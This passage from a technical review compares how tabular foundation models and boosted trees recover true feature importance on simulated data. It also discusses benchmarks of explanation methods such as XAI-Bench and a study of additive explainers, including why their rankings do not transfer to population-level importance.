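The foundation models did clearly worse than the boosted trees in one scenario, which used the product formula, 1,000 rows, 50 features and a correlation of 0.9. F1 was 0.67 for TabPFN-3, 0.57 for TabICLv2 and an average of 0.75 for the boosted trees. Ten of the 15 drivers in that scenario belong to redundant pairs, and each explains only about an additional 0.8% of the outcome's variance once its partner is known. It is unclear why boosted trees would be better at detecting such weak drivers, since they predicted worse than the foundation models on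 this formula overall.

### Shapley importance

Under SAGE, the foundation models and the boosted trees scored nearly the same. On the nonlinear formula, Spearman's correlation was 0.80 for TabPFN-3, 0.81 for TabICLv2, and between 0.79 and 0.82 for the boosted trees. F1 was 0.91 for both foundation models and 0.90 to 0.91 for the boosted trees. The groups differed more on the product formula, where XGBoost had a Spearman correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.74 for TabPFN-3, but CatBoost reached 0.70.

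Some of this closeness probably comes from the SAGE calculation. On the linear formula, all six models had an RMSE between 0.044 and 0.047, although XGBoost's excess risk was more than eight times the elastic net's. If the fitted models were the main source of error, their RMSEs should differ more. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen computed SAGE on only 128 rows per replication, which seems to have added a similar amount of error to every model's scores.

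An error of that size can change the order of the features. In the linear scenarios with a correlation of 0.9, the four non-null features have true Shapley shares of 0.31, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.21. The gaps between adjacent unequal shares are 0.06 and 0.04, about as large as the typical error. So we can infer little about the model from a rank correlation of 0.7 or 0.8 here.

### What other measures changed

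Yasenov and Adams-Cohen repeated the comparison with three other measures. One was Kendall's correlation, which hardly changed the order of the models.

The foundation models also did better than the boosted trees on marginal importance when measured by mean absolute deviation, which is the MAE of the scaled scores. On the nonlinear formula, the elastic net was worst by RMSE (0.139, against 0.098 for XGBoost), but XGBoost was worst by mean absolute deviation (0.081, against 0.076 for the elastic net). The elastic net made large errors on a few features, which squaring magnifies, while XGBoost made smaller errors on many.

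The third measure made more difference. It replaces F1 with the share of the total absolute score that falls on features whose true score is zero. On the linear formula, XGBoost had a respectable marginal F1 of 0.88, yet 60% of its total score fell on such features. The share was 3% for TabPFN-3 and 14% for TabICLv2. A low share can also be misleading. In the nonlinear scenarios, the elastic net put only 7% of its score on the wrong features, but its F1 was 0.55 because it gave most of its score to a few of the right features and missed the rest.

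### Doubts about the comparison

The largest doubt concerns the boosted trees' settings. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tuned each package once per replication, on all the features, by trying ten configurations. They then reused the chosen settings, including the number of trees, for every refit. A model tuned to use several hundred trees on 50 features therefore used just as many when refit on one feature, with nothing to stop it from fitting noise.

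On the product formula, XGBoost's total of 6.49 averages about 22% of the outcome's variance per feature. Nearly all of that must come from single-feature models that predicted worse than a constant.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen acknowledge that this protocol may explain part of the foundation models' advantage. The results suggest that it explains a good deal of it. The gap was widest for single-feature refitting, which departs furthest from the tuning conditions. It was smaller for LOCO, which removes only one feature, so the old settings should still roughly fit. It almost disappeared for SAGE, which refits nothing, though SAGE's sampling error and its restriction to ten features could also have hidden a gap. But the foundation models predicted better than the boosted trees with all features present, so some advantage would probably survive fairer tuning. A model that needs no tuning is also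 a real benefit to an analyst who doesn't want to tune 50 separate models.

The simulated data may also suit the foundation models because they resemble the tables used in training. Most of TabICLv2's training steps used artificial tables with 1,024 rows and up to 100 features. The simulated tables here have 200 or 1,000 training rows and 10 or 50 features, and they too come from formulas with added noise, although the networks never saw these particular tables. All the features are normally distributed, with no categorical features or missing values. Real tables are messier, and the models' success at predicting real outcomes doesn't show how well they would recover feature importance in real data.

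To fill in missing features, SAGE drew from the true distribution of the inputs, which no analyst has, instead of an estimated one. This was the case for all six models, so the comparison between them is fair, but SAGE's absolute accuracy is probably overstated. SAGE ran only with ten features, so there is no evidence about Shapley scores in the larger tables.

The undefined correlations affect only the elastic net. Nearly all of them occurred on the product formula, where the elastic net had learned nothing, so leaving them out doesn't change the conclusion.

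The study made two further compromises to reduce computation. With 200 rows and 50 features, it computed LOCO scores for only 10 of the 30 null features, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. It also ran TabPFN-3 as an average of four versions of the model instead of the usual eight, though the difference was negligible in the two scenarios checked.

### XAI-Bench

Earlier benchmarks measured how well an explanation describes one prediction of one model. In 2021 Liu and colleagues released XAI-Bench, a library of artificial datasets for this purpose. Its main experiments use normally distributed features with the same correlation between every pair, and outcomes that are linear, stepped or curved functions of those features. They trained a model on 1,000 rows, explained its predictions for 100 other rows and repeated each experiment ten times.

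The true scores are the Shapley values for each prediction of the fitted model. Calculating them requires the average prediction given the values of any group of features. On real data this average can only be approximated, but here the team knew the distribution of the features.

The study compared seven explanation methods with a baseline of random numbers. LIME fits a linear model to the predictions near the row being explained. MAPLE is similar but uses a forest of decision trees to decide which training rows count as near. SHAPR is a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations between features. The table shows six of the methods and the baseline for a neural network on curved data, with features correlated at 0.5. Faithfulness is the correlation between the features' scores and the change in the prediction when each feature in turn is replaced by values consistent with the other features.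 Infidelity measures how badly the scores predict the effect of random feature changes on the prediction, so lower is better.

| Method | Correlation with true Shapley values | Faithfulness | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.036 |
| SHAP | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.050 |
| LIME | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.053 |
| MAPLE | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.019 |
| L2X | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.025 |
| breakDown | −0.13 | 0.11 | 0.126 |
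| Random numbers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.114 |

The best method depends on the measure. MAPLE ranked fourth on the first two measures and first on the third. breakDown ranked first on a fourth measure, monotonicity, with 0.56, but random numbers scored 0.53, so this measure hardly distinguishes even the top method from chance. L2X was at an obvious disadvantage because it had only 1,000 rows here, while its inventors trained it on a million.

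Explanations generally became less faithful as the correlation between features rose. On linear data with independent features, most methods scored above 0.9 for faithfulness. LIME's score fell by as much as 90% when the correlation reached 0.99.

### Additive explainers on additive models

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, generated 2,000 random formulas with 2 to 1,024 features and let the explanation methods query each formula directly instead of a trained model. Each formula is a sum of terms, and the truth is the amount each term adds to the prediction for a given row. The inputs are independent and uniform between −1 and 1.

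A term in a formula may contain two or three features, but the methods give one number per feature, so Carmichael and Scheirer group the features that share a term and compare totals. For example, at the point (0.5, 0.8, 0.5), the terms of $X_1 + X_2X_3$ contribute 0.5 and 0.4. SHAP would give the three features 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, which counts as perfect because the last two add up to 0.4. Scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0 would also count as perfect, so the test doesn't measure whether a method divides an interaction sensibly. If the terms linked all the features into one group, any method whose scores add up to the prediction would pass. To guard against this, they also report how closely the groups match the formula's own terms.

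Of the five methods, SHAP came closest to the truth. All five got worse as the formulas had more features, more interactions, and interactions among more features. Many of the runs failed. SHAP produced explanations for 91% of the formulas, partial dependence for 82%, MAPLE for 80%, SHAPR for 40% and LIME for 39%. LIME seemed to improve with more features, because the formulas it could still explain were the simple ones. The methods' averages are hard to compare because they cover such different sets of formulas.

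They also trained additive models on four real datasets and again took the truth from the models' terms. They measured cosine distance, which is 0 when two sets of scores are proportional. For one such model of Boston house prices, the average distance from the truth was 0.001 for SHAP, 0.11 for SHAPR, 0.34 for partial dependence, 0.65 for MAPLE and 0.71 for LIME.

### Why these rankings do not carry over

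The two benchmarks disagree about SHAP and SHAPR largely because they define the truth differently. Liu and colleagues used Shapley values that account for correlations between features, which are what SHAPR tries to estimate. These values can give credit to a feature the model ignores if it is correlated with one the model uses. Carmichael and Scheirer took the model's own terms as the truth, so they count any such credit as an error. The two definitions agree on the random formulas, whose inputs are independent, so SHAPR's poor results there must have another cause, probably the difficulty of estimating the input distribution.

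Neither benchmark's known truth describes the population. If the neural network in XAI-Bench had learned to rely on a null feature, a method would have to report that reliance to get a full score. The formulas in the second benchmark have no outcome data, so there is no accuracy for a feature to improve. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods for explaining single predictions, treats SAGE as a borderline case because it divides up the model's performance over the whole dataset.

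Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, faced the same distinction in a newer benchmark for explanations of single predictions. The benchmark takes its truth from the formula that generated the data, but the explanations describe a fitted classifier. Katakam had to leave out misclassified rows because the classifier may have used different features from the formula there, which would make a correct explanation look wrong.

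Even with a perfect model, the correct feature ranking for one row can differ from the correct ranking for the population. For $f(X) = 2X_1 + X_2$ with independent standard normal features, $X_1$ has four times the population importance of $X_2$. But in a row with $X_1 = 0.1$ and $X_2 = 1$, the contributions are 0.2 and 1. $X_2$ contributes more than $X_1$ in about 30% of all rows. For this reason, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues reject a global truth as a standard for methods that explain single predictions. The same objection applies equally to using the truth for a single row to judge methods that measure population importance.

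Averaging over rows doesn't fix this, because it reduces some errors more than others. If a method gives a null feature a random error in each row, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5, the average of the signed scores is close to zero, but the average of the absolute scores, as in mean absolute SHAP, is 0.40. Two methods with the same accuracy on single predictions can therefore give population scores of very different quality.
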